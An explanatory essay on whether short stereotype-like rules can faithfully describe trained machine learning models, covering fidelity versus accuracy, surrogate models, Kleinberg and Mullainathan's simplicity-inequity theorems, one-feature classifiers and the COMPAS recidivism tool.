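# Can Simple Rules Describe What High-Dimensional Machine Learning Models Do?

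## What it means for a simple rule to describe a learned model

A machine learning model is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs whose details are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Current models combine their inputs using anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers. People still describe these models in single sentences, such as "the bank's model refuses anyone with a recent missed payment" or "the chatbot recommends walking whenever the place is near." Whether such a sentence is true depends on exactly what it claims and how many exceptions it allows.

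### Models, networks and language models

A model is a function that maps inputs to outputs, which is how Rao (2025) defines an AI system in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. In a loan model, the input is a list of facts about an applicant, called features, and the output is a probability of default. A model is "high-dimensional" when this list is long. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, simplify a loan-default model with 42 features. Even if all 42 were yes-or-no questions, they would allow about 4.4 trillion different applicants, too many for anyone to compare a rule with the model on all of them.

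The simplest models multiply each feature by a number, its weight, and add up the results. A neural network repeats this many times. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs, and the layer's outputs, its activations, become the inputs of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on known examples. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examines a network for predicting medical insurance costs that has a layer of 32 neurons, a layer of 16 and a single output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out how odd it is that researchers know every weight and can compute every output exactly but still do not understand the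 system.

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers carry information between positions in the text and other layers process each position separately. To write a sentence, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So a rule about a language model is ultimately a rule about probabilities, such as that a certain cue makes a certain word more likely.

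### Stereotype-like rules

A stereotype-like rule maps one or a few cues to a conclusion and ignores the rest of the input. The name follows Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), which connects simplified prediction functions to the psychology of stereotypes.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) gives a loan example using data from the credit-scoring company FICO. In this data, 812 people (8.2 per cent) meet three conditions: an external risk score of 71 or less, a credit inquiry within about the last month, and at most 84 per cent of credit accounts free of any delinquency. The model predicts a high risk of default for all 812, so the rule has no exceptions in the data, but it doesn't describe the model's predictions for anyone else.

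An example from language models is a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put versions of the question to seven models with public weights, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six of the seven favoured walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference followed a curve of the same shape when the errand was a visit to a coffee shop. The rule "near, so walk" therefore describes much of what these models do, but it omits the effect of the errand, since the car wash reduced the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount across the curve. Such a rule is a heuristic, meaning that it gives the right answer on many inputs but doesn't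 solve the whole task.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who describes a model by a simple rule may be making any of three claims. The task claim is that the rule performs the task as well as the model. The fidelity claim is that the rule gives the same outputs as the model, including its mistakes. The mechanism claim is that the rule describes the steps the model follows to produce its outputs.

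An example with six invented loan applicants is enough to distinguish the task claim from the fidelity claim. The rule in this example predicts default for anyone with a recent missed payment.

| Applicant | Missed payment | Rents home | What happened | Model's prediction | Rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | default | default | default |
| B | yes | no | default | repay | default |
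| C | yes | no | repaid | repay | default |
| D | no | yes | default | default | repay |
| E | no | yes | repaid | default | repay |
| F | no | no | repaid | repay | repay |

The rule is right about applicants A, B, E and F, and the model is right about A, C, D and F, so they are equally accurate on the task. But they give the same output only for A and F. The rule therefore misdescribes what the model does for four of the six applicants, while tossing a coin would get three wrong on average.

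The example is deliberately extreme. Two predictors can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If each is 95 per cent accurate, they must agree on at least 90 per cent of cases. Far more disagreement is possible in lending. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) reports a simple rule set for FICO's home-equity data that is 71 per cent accurate. A second predictor with the same accuracy could disagree with it on as many as 58 per cent of applicants.

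In practice, equally accurate models do differ. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) recounts an experiment by the statistician Leo Breiman, who retrained a neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. According to earlier work reviewed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), equally accurate models conflict most near the boundary between two decisions, and the conflicts disproportionately affect people from minority groups. Lumadjeng and colleagues also found, across four financial datasets, that shortening a rule could reduce its fidelity faster than its predictive performance, so a short rule could still classify well when it no longer matched the model closely.

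The claim about mechanism requires still more evidence. In the table, a different rule, "predict default for anyone who rents", also matches the model on all six applicants. But if the model uses income and debt, never receives housing status as an input, and the renters among these six happen to owe the most, then the renting rule is perfectly faithful on the sample but wrong about how the model works. Testing a seventh applicant who rents and owes nothing would probably expose the error. Even agreement on every possible input would not establish the mechanism, because two programs can compute the same function by different steps. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition while another looks up the product in a stored table.

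Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement of outputs "behavioural faithfulness". They reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for a description whose intermediate steps closely match the model's activations layer by layer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, shows how much agreement can drop when the comparison goes beyond the final answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score was 0.719 for agreement in predictions and 0.168 for agreement on how much individual words mattered to the answer.

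The car wash example supports a similar point using behaviour alone. The answer "drive" is equally consistent with a model whose output depends on the car having to be there and a model that prefers the cautious option regardless. Li and colleagues separate the two by changing the errand, since someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. They built 100 pairs of scenarios like this. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action almost every time when the hidden constraint applied, but it also did so in 18 per cent of trials when the constraint was absent, compared with about 10 per cent for human raters. Li and colleagues rightly limit their conclusions to behaviour, because the pairs rule out some candidate rules but don't show what happens inside the model.

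### How to measure the fit

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a rule's output matches the model's, whereas accuracy measures how often an output matches the truth. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity for classifiers as this agreement rate. Agreement can be high simply because the model gives one output most of the time. If a model predicts default for one applicant in twenty, a rule that never predicts default agrees with it 95 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance, so that rule scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

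A rule that agrees closely with a model must also reproduce the model's errors. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the lengths. The smallest models would have answered more questions correctly if they had followed their own figures. But a simple statistical predictor that used only surface cues, such as which river is more famous, predicted their answers better than those figures did.

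For numerical outputs the usual measure is the share of variance explained, or R squared. Let f be the model and g a surrogate, meaning a simple model that someone has fitted to imitate f's outputs. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

which is 1 if g reproduces f exactly and 0 if g does no better than always giving f's average. When the target is the true outcome instead of f, the same formula measures success at the task. Eshbaugh computed both for the insurance network. A linear surrogate reached 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs, where the network scored 0.87 and a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. So fidelity can be high while the task claim fails. The gap is a little surprising: had the network learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear imitation of the network and the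 best linear model of the data would coincide. The difference has to come from the network's own errors, or from the fitting and the sample.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of target, and a fidelity score is hard to interpret without a named set of inputs. In Eshbaugh's second case, a network learned Californian house values from the middle 80 per cent of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth.

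Precision and recall suit rules that flag only some cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that the rule flags. In the table above, the missed-payment rule flags A, B and C. Two of those three defaulted, and the rule missed one defaulter, D, so precision and recall are both two thirds. If the target class is instead the cases the model predicts will default, both fall to one third.

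Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, use precision and recall to score rules for language models. One form of rule is that "English" becomes more likely when "speaks" follows an earlier mention of a Canadian city. They test whether such rules predict when an internal feature is active. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a recognisable property of the text. Their test sets hold equal numbers of texts that activate the feature strongly and texts that do not activate it at all, which inflates precision when the feature is rare in ordinary text. A rule that catches 90 per cent of the active cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others has a precision of about 95 per cent on a balanced set, but below 2 per cent if the feature is active once in a thousand words.

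All these measures either compare outputs or compare a rule with one internal signal. To get evidence about mechanism, researchers need to intervene on the network. One way is ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the network and observing how the output changes. They use it to test a proposed circuit, a subset of the network's parts that accounts for its behaviour on one task. The behaviour should disappear when they ablate the circuit and stay more or less intact when they ablate everything else.

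Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, combine ablation with the other measures. TabPFNv2, one of the models they study, is a transformer that receives a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels. Their rule for it is a weighted vote in which each labelled row votes for its own label, with a weight equal to the attention it receives in one late layer. Across 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the model's. When the researchers made the attention in that layer uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always predicting the most common label. This shows that the model depends on the attention pattern, but not that the pattern alone is enough to produce its predictions. Biloš and colleagues say that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes.

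Biloš and colleagues accept a rule as faithful only if it passes four tests: correlation, accuracy within three percentage points, a kappa of at least 0.8, and survival of an intervention that preserves only the parts named in the rule. For TabPFNv2, the vote passed on 40 of the 49 datasets. TabICLv2 has nearly the same accuracy, but the vote fails badly on it. The rule that works for TabICLv2 assigns each row to the class whose average internal representation is nearest. The researchers write in one passage that their rules are not claims about internal computation, although they present the study as a whole as a mechanistic account.

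A drop in accuracy after ablation can also mislead us about what the removed part did. Bypassing a component of TabPFNv2's first block reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier that read the labels from a later layer by 37.6 percentage points. A new classifier, trained on the damaged network, could still recover the labels better than chance. The information was still present, but in a form that the rest of the network could not use.

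### Why length belongs beside the fit

A lookup table fits any model perfectly. If it lists every applicant with the model's output, its agreement, precision and recall are all 100 per cent, but it doesn't help with an applicant who isn't listed. The equivalent for a network is a complete record of every calculation on a given input. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that such a record is a valid explanation and available for any network, but judge it a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

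A fit score therefore needs a description length beside it, meaning the amount of text or code needed to state the description in full, including exceptions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) formalises the trade-off between fit and length as minimising |H| + |D:H|, the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. If the data are the model's six predictions in the loan table, the missed-payment rule needs four exceptions and saves almost nothing over listing all six. The renting rule needs no exceptions, so it gives a shorter description even though it is not the model's actual mechanism. Compression therefore does not establish that a rule is the mechanism either.

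Comparisons between descriptions can mislead if they leave out length. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compares surrogates for 32 models. The surrogates that a language model wrote differed from the original models' outputs by 0.126 on average (in log-odds, a rescaled probability), against 0.186 for an analyst's. They also had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. The extra terms may explain some of the better fit.

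Rao proves that any description shorter than the shortest program that computes the model must differ from the model on some input. The theorem does not determine how often they differ. A short rule may fail on a handful of strange cases or on half of all applicants, so Rao studies how small the error can get for each limit on the rule's length in bits.

The length of a rule depends in turn on the language available for writing it. The 42-feature model of Lumadjeng and colleagues is a single product of powers that takes one line of algebra, but hardly anyone could use it. They translate such models into formats that lenders already know. In their worked example, they derive a tally and a scorecard from the same equation. High credit utilisation, short employment and low age each count against an applicant. The tally gives each condition one point and flags anyone with at least two. The scorecard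 gives them 5, 3 and 1 points respectively and flags anyone with at least six. The tally flags a young applicant with a short work history and low utilisation, who gets two points, but the scorecard gives the same applicant four points and does not.

Rao cites a theorem that, for general-purpose programming languages, changing the language alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed constant. That constant can be larger than a ten-word rule, so the theorem is of little use for rules that short. It also doesn't cover decision trees and if-then lists, which are not general-purpose languages. Some functions that take one short sentence to describe in English, such as parity (whether a count is even or odd), need enormous trees. Human readers also need more than shortness, since a zip file is short but explains nothing.

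For a network, we must also choose what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, of the weights that matter on a given input, and of the computation itself. Its method shortens the description of the weights, but the paper calls this description only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

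## What is lost when many features are reduced to a few cues

A rule with one or two cues gives the same answer for everyone who shares those cues, however much they differ in other ways. Kleinberg and Mullainathan model this mathematically as stereotyping. They prove that treating these people alike loses more than accuracy whenever one group starts out at a disadvantage. Their argument also applies to descriptions of trained models, because the function being simplified can be the model itself.

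### Merging people into cells

The setting is a competition for something scarce, such as a job, a loan or a college place. Each applicant has k yes-or-no features, written x, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f(x) gives the applicant's true qualification. Group membership has no effect on it, so two people with the same features are equally qualified. The disadvantage lies in how often each group has the good features. Let μ(x, A) be the share of the population that has features x and belongs to A. Then, whenever f(x) is greater than f(x′),

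$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}$$

In words, the better the features, the more members of A there are for each member of D.

A simplification sorts people into cells and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's true average of f. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as "red cars" fixes the colour and kind of object but not the age or maker. Dropping features from a model and using a decision tree both produce such cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the scoring function simple if at least one cell mixes people with different qualifications. The decision-maker ranks applicants by score and admits the top fraction. Efficiency is the average qualification of those admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from D.

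Kleinberg and Mullainathan work through an example with two features, which is easier to follow with numbers filled in. Half the applicants belong to each group. Applicants with both features have a qualification of 1, and everyone else is close to 0. In group A, 90 per cent have the first feature and 80 per cent have the second. In group D the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. The two features are independent within each group, so 37 per cent of all applicants have both. If the decision-maker admits 37 per cent, four ways of ranking give these results:

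| Ranking uses | Average qualification of those admitted | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1.00 | 2.7% |
| First feature only | 0.74 | 10.0% |
| First feature, but D applicants with both features go first | 0.742 | 10.6% |
| First feature and group | 0.80 | 0% |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that for every simple function, some more complex function does at least as well on efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. The third row of the table shows this kind of improvement. But the full model in the table admits far fewer people from D than the one-feature rule does, so the theorem doesn't prove that the full model is fairer than the simple rule. The ranking that beats the one-feature rule on both efficiency and equity uses group membership in D's favour, and the gain at this admission rate is tiny.

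The proof works by finding a few people whom the simple rule ranks too low. It starts with a cell that contains both groups and a mix of qualifications. The cell does not specify group membership, so every combination of features in it occurs in both D and A. The D applicants with the best combination are therefore better qualified than the cell's average. Moving a small fraction of them into a new cell gives them a higher score, so the people who move up the ranking are both better qualified and from D. If the fraction is small enough, the rest of the old cell keeps its place.

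The harder case is a function whose mixed cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, for at least one combination of features, applicants from A must then get a higher score than applicants from D. These applicants are equally qualified, so the function can be improved by moving some of the D applicants up, some of the A applicants down, or some of each into a shared cell in between. Moving only some of the applicants with identical features means picking them at random, which few admissions offices would want to defend. For a slightly wider class of simplifications, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example that only random splitting can improve.

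### How group membership becomes useful

The second theorem concerns functions that ignore group membership. If any cell of such a function mixes people of different qualification, adding group membership makes the function more efficient and less equitable. A's share grows with each step up in qualification, so the members of A in a mixed cell are better qualified on average than the members of D. Splitting the cell by group therefore raises the score of its A members and lowers the score of its D members. In the table, the split raises the average qualification from 0.74 to 0.80, and nobody from D is admitted. A decision-maker who knew both features would gain nothing from also knowing the group.

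Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a college that stops reading admissions essays. If fewer applicants from group D have strong essays, because their schools had less money, then an applicant's group helps predict the quality of the unread essay. They also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One of the main interpretations is that employers used race to guess who had a record.

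The proof does not require f to be the truth about anyone, so f can be the score of a trained model that never receives group membership. If the model's scores satisfy the disadvantage condition, anyone who summarises it with a few cues will get a closer fit by adding "and it prefers group A", because splitting a cell into two parts with different averages always reduces the squared error. The added statement is still false as a claim about the model's mechanism.

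In a more extreme example from the same paper, the function is a majority vote over three features. Members of group A have each feature with probability 1 − ε, and members of group D have each with probability ε. When ε is 0.1, the rule "A means yes, D means no" matches the vote for 97.2 per cent of people, compared with 91.0 per cent for a rule based on any one of the three features. The best one-cue description therefore mentions group membership, the only variable that the vote does not use.

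These results depend on a demanding definition of disadvantage, which requires more than a lower average for D. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's counterexample, A has an average qualification of 0.182 and D has one of 0.174. But among people who have the more important of two features, D averages 0.825 and A averages 0.72, and D is also slightly ahead among people who lack it. A simple rule that uses this feature and the group then favours D, and no other rule improves on it in both respects. The results also depend on the definition of simplicity. A weighted sum of all the features is simple in an everyday sense, but it doesn't merge people into cells, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to it.

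### Why a striking cue can be a poor summary

The cells in this model at least have accurate averages. Human stereotypes often do not, and Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer an account of how they go wrong. They start from an idea of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that people judge a trait to be typical of a group when it is much more common there than elsewhere. Let π(t, G) be the share of group G that is of type t, and let −G be the group that people compare G with. The representativeness of t is the ratio

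$$R(t) = \frac{\pi(t,G)}{\pi(t,-G)}$$

Representative types come to mind more easily, so people overweight them. In one version of the model, the share that people believe to be of type t is

$$\pi^{st}(t,G) = \frac{\pi(t,G)\,R(t)^{\theta}}{\sum_s \pi(s,G)\,R(s)^{\theta}}$$

where θ measures the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0, beliefs are accurate.

Bordalo and colleagues' leading example is the belief that people in Florida are old. In the census figures they use, 17.4 per cent of Floridians are 65 or over, compared with 13.1 per cent of the United States population. The ratio of these shares, 1.33, is the highest for any age bracket. The most common bracket in Florida is 20 to 44, with 31.7 per cent, but its ratio is only 0.94 because it is more common nationally. With θ = 1, the formula gives 23 per cent as the share of Floridians people believe are 65 or over. With θ = 3, the believed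 share rises to 36 per cent, and people believe this is the largest age bracket in Florida.

Bordalo and colleagues prove that this kind of error is unavoidable when two groups have the same types in the same order of frequency, because the most representative type is then not the most common one for at least one of the groups. Stereotypes are more accurate when the groups are very different, as when people think of Swedes as blond. A stereotype also depends on which group is used for comparison. In a laboratory experiment, Bordalo and colleagues kept a group of everyday objects unchanged but altered the group shown beside it, and participants' estimates shifted towards whatever had become distinctive.

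People who describe a trained model can make the same mistake. Imagine a loan model that refuses half of all applicants. Of the people it refuses, 10 per cent have been bankrupt, compared with 1 per cent of the people it accepts. "It refuses bankrupts" is a natural summary, because bankruptcy is ten times as common among the refused. As a rule for predicting refusals, it has a precision of 91 per cent but a recall of only 10 per cent, since nine in ten of the people refused have never been bankrupt.

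### One vote among many

How closely a single cue can match a model depends on how the model combines its features. A majority vote is a useful test because it weights all features equally. Suppose the model answers yes if more than half of n yes-or-no features are yes, where n is odd and each feature is an independent fair coin toss. The task is to predict the model's answer from one feature.

If the other n − 1 features are tied, the chosen feature decides the vote and always agrees with the result. If they are not tied, one side leads by at least two and the chosen feature cannot change the outcome, so it agrees half the time. The probability of agreement is therefore one half plus half the probability of a tie:

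$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{n}}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}$$

A single feature matches the majority vote of all n features 75 per cent of the time when n = 3, but only 54 per cent when n = 101. For large n, its advantage over guessing is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Adding a few more cues helps very little, since a majority taken over 5 of the 101 features matches the full vote 58 per cent of the time. It takes 51 features to reach 75 per cent and 91 to reach 90 per cent. This model has a very short exact description ("count the features and see which side has more"), but no rule that ignores most of the features matches it closely.

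A few features predict the majority vote better when the features are correlated. Suppose a hidden coin toss influences all 101 features, and each feature independently matches the coin with probability 0.7. The correlation between any two features is only 0.16, yet the majority almost always matches the coin because random variation across 101 features mostly averages out. A single feature therefore agrees with the vote 70 per cent of the time, and a majority of five features does so 84 per cent of the time. If the hidden coin is group membership, the group alone predicts more than 99.99 per cent of votes, although the model never receives it as an input.

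Whether a short rule can match a model's outputs depends much less on the number of features in the model than on how many independent ways the inputs vary in the cases where someone uses the rule. In most real data, features overlap heavily. Income, postcode and education, for example, all carry some of the same information. This overlap makes short rules more faithful than they are in the coin-toss calculation, but it also makes them vulnerable. If the features stop moving together, the one-cue rule's agreement with the model can fall back towards 54 per cent even though the model has not changed.

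### When other evidence outweighs a group cue

What happens to a stereotype when a model also has information about the individual? Suppose 30 per cent of people in one group and 10 per cent in another have some property, such as defaulting on a loan. An ideal predictor's estimates are convenient to express in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. The two base rates correspond to log-odds of −0.85 and −2.20, so the group cue makes a difference of 1.35.

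Now add cues about the individual. Each is positive for two thirds of the people who have the property and for one third of those who don't. If the cues are independent of one another, and of the group, once the answer is known, the evidence adds up:

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{group base rate} + (\text{positive cues} - \text{negative cues})\times \ln 2$$

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, changing one cue from negative to positive moves the total by 1.39, slightly more than changing the group does. If the predictor answers yes whenever the probability exceeds one half, and the two groups are the same size, the results are as follows.

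| | 5 individual cues | 50 individual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cues needed in the 30 per cent group | 4 | 26 |
| Positive cues needed in the 10 per cent group | 5 | 27 |
| People whose answer depends on their group | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 220 |

With 50 cues, a description of the predictor that leaves out the group would be wrong about very few people, because the other cues outweigh the group cue for most of them. But the group cue still has its full weight, and it decides the prediction for the few people near the boundary. Of two people with 26 positive cues each, the one from the first group gets a probability of 63 per cent and the one from the second gets 31 per cent.

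The result is different when the other features explain why the groups differ. Suppose that people with high debts default 40 per cent of the time and everyone else 5 per cent of the time, whatever their group. If five sevenths of the first group and one seventh of the second have high debts, the overall default rates are again 30 and 10 per cent. But once the predictor knows a person's debts, the group adds no information, and its correct weight falls from 1.35 to zero. Statisticians say that this single feature screens off the group, which 50 cues of the earlier kind could not do.

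An outweighed cue and a screened-off cue can produce almost identical overall agreement rates. They can be separated directly by changing the group while keeping every other input fixed, which moves the probability if the cue is outweighed but not if it is screened off. Word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words, carry gender stereotypes about occupations. In a model that reads a whole sentence, those stereotypes might also be either outweighed or screened off.

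Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model assumes screening off, since qualification depends only on the features. Their second theorem describes what happens when a simplification removes the feature that does the screening. In the debt example, if a lender simplified its model by deleting debt, group membership would be worth 1.35 again.

The figures for 50 cues also overstate the value of individual evidence. If the 50 cues were ten copies each of five facts, they would contain no more information than the five. Real datasets fall somewhere between fully independent cues and exact copies, so we can't tell how far a model's inputs have diluted a stereotype by counting them.

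### Evidence that a few cues can be enough

Rules with very few cues often predict outcomes about as well as complicated models. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single feature. His program, 1R, builds one rule for each feature by assigning each of its values, or ranges of values, to a class, then keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. Holte compared 1R with C4.5, then a leading program for building decision trees, on 16 datasets that researchers used to test learning programs. He trained both on two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

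On average, the one-feature rules were 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the trees. Most of this gap came from two datasets. The rule scored 67.6 per cent on chess endgames and the tree 99.2, while on soybean diseases the rule scored 81.0 and the tree 97.5. Without these two datasets, the gap was 3.1 points. The soybean gap may be partly due to the fact that a one-feature rule can distinguish only as many classes as its feature has values, and most features in that dataset have few.

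Some of the near-ties make the simple rules look better than they are. On the breast cancer data, 1R scored 68.7 per cent and the tree 72.0, but always predicting the more common class would have scored 70.3. 1R also did worse than this baseline on the hepatitis data. The datasets may have offered little for any program to learn, and Holte notes that few systems had beaten the baseline on either by more than two points. The voting records of members of the United States Congress are a more convincing case. One vote identified a member's party 95.2 per cent of the time, against 95.6 per cent for the tree. In a version of the data without the most informative vote, the rule fell to 86.8 per cent and the tree to 89.4, so another vote must have carried much of the same information.

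*In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argues that the remaining difference in accuracy is significant, though small in absolute terms. This seems right for many uses. On a dataset of mushrooms, the single-feature rule was 98.4 per cent accurate and the tree made no errors. The rule's 1.6 per cent error rate would matter to anyone using it to decide which mushrooms are safe to eat.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes kept several features but didn't try to find the best weights for them. The weights in an improper model come from intuition, from imitating an expert's judgements, or from giving every feature the same weight. Dawes presented evidence that these models predict numerical outcomes, such as students' grades, better than expert intuition does. One of his examples predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how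 often they fight from how often they have sex.

A short calculation shows why the weights can matter so little. Suppose the best score for some outcome gives four independent cues, each with the same spread, weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation between this score and one with equal weights is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{1^2+2^2+3^2+4^2}} \approx 0.91$$

Using only the strongest cue gives a correlation of 0.73, so rough weights on all four cues lose much less than an exact weight on one. Equal weights do badly when one cue dominates. If the best weights were 10, 1, 1 and 1, the correlation would be 0.64. Equal weights are also useless if nobody knows whether a cue counts for or against the outcome. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, adds that part of the expertise goes into choosing the variables, as when Dawes picked sex and fights rather than something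 irrelevant.

The equal-weight models Dawes studied use every feature they include, which makes them closer to the majority vote than to a stereotype. People nonetheless often cite Dawes in support of rules that ignore most of the evidence. His work also includes a case where a model's accuracy differs from its fidelity to what it imitates. If a linear model that imitates an expert predicts better than the expert, it must disagree with the expert in some cases, and those disagreements are part of why it is more accurate.

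The best-known recent example involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), it had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear predictor with two features, age and number of prior convictions, was "nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137 features." They also asked untrained people on the internet to make predictions from short descriptions of defendants. These people's average results scored 67 per cent and COMPAS scored 65.2 per cent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*.

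The gap between 2 features and 137 may be smaller than it sounds. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, a later critique of COMPAS, says the tool uses "up to 137 variables" from a questionnaire. If a given risk score draws on only some of the answers, the two-feature predictor has matched a model with fewer than 137 inputs. The critique also objects that entering so many answers by hand leaves room for typing errors and missing data. That is an argument for a shorter model even when it is no more accurate.

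Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that another team, led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, matched COMPAS with rules short enough to fit on a business card, based on age, sex and prior convictions. Dressel and Farid also tried more complicated algorithms, but none improved on their two-feature version. Farid's explanation was that the data contain no further signal.

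### Equal accuracy when many models tie

If Farid is right about the missing signal, many different models should do equally well. The set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman's 32 neural networks with about the same test error belonged to one such set.

Noise in the outcomes makes these sets larger. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants have a one-half chance of reoffending, given all the data about them. A model can answer yes or no for each of them without changing its expected accuracy, so two models could disagree about all of them and still perform equally well on average. A larger set is more likely to contain a short model. This would explain the business-card rules, but it gives no reason to think that a complicated model in the same set behaves like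 the short one.

Two predictors can disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates. Holte's one-vote rule and decision tree could therefore have disagreed on at most 9.2 per cent of members of Congress, but for his breast cancer data the limit was 59 per cent of patients. Two predictors of recidivism that are each about 65 per cent accurate could disagree on up to 70 per cent of defendants. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 55 per cent, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses.

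Age and prior convictions are strong cues that both predictors probably share, so COMPAS and the two-feature predictor likely agree more often than that. But the accuracy figures are not enough to determine how often they agree, and the same limitation applies to Rudin's rules and most of Holte's. These results all support the claim that a short rule can do the task as well as a longer model. Showing that COMPAS itself relies mostly on age and prior convictions would require comparing the rule's output with the COMPAS score for each defendant.

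## Fitting short rules to a trained model from the outside

An analyst can check whether age and prior convictions explain COMPAS scores using only the model's inputs and outputs. An analyst can also search for a rule this way, by treating a model's outputs as labels and training a surrogate to predict them. The surrogate may be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or, for a language model, a table of word statistics.

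### Training a tree on a model's outputs

Suppose an analyst wants a surrogate for a loan model. She gathers or invents some applicants, runs the model on them, and records its predictions in place of the true outcomes. A standard program then fits a small decision tree to these records. Each branching point applies a test, such as whether income exceeds some amount, and each end point, or leaf, holds a prediction. Finally, she counts how often the tree and the model agree on new applicants, since a large enough tree can memorise the old ones.

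A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default, but its model can label any number of invented applicants. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used such labels to fix a weakness of ordinary decision-tree programs. An ordinary program divides its data at every branching point, so it has few cases left for choosing the tests near the bottom of the tree. Their program, TREPAN, generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests higher up and uses the trained network to label them. In their experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.

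TREPAN next expands the unfinished leaf with the largest product of two numbers, the share of inputs that reach the leaf and the tree's rate of disagreement with the network there. A leaf that receives 10 per cent of inputs and disagrees on 30 per cent of them (a product of 0.03) is expanded before one that receives 40 per cent and disagrees on 5 per cent (0.02). Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and fitted them to small networks, with at most 40 hidden neurons, on four tasks.

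| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Network errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

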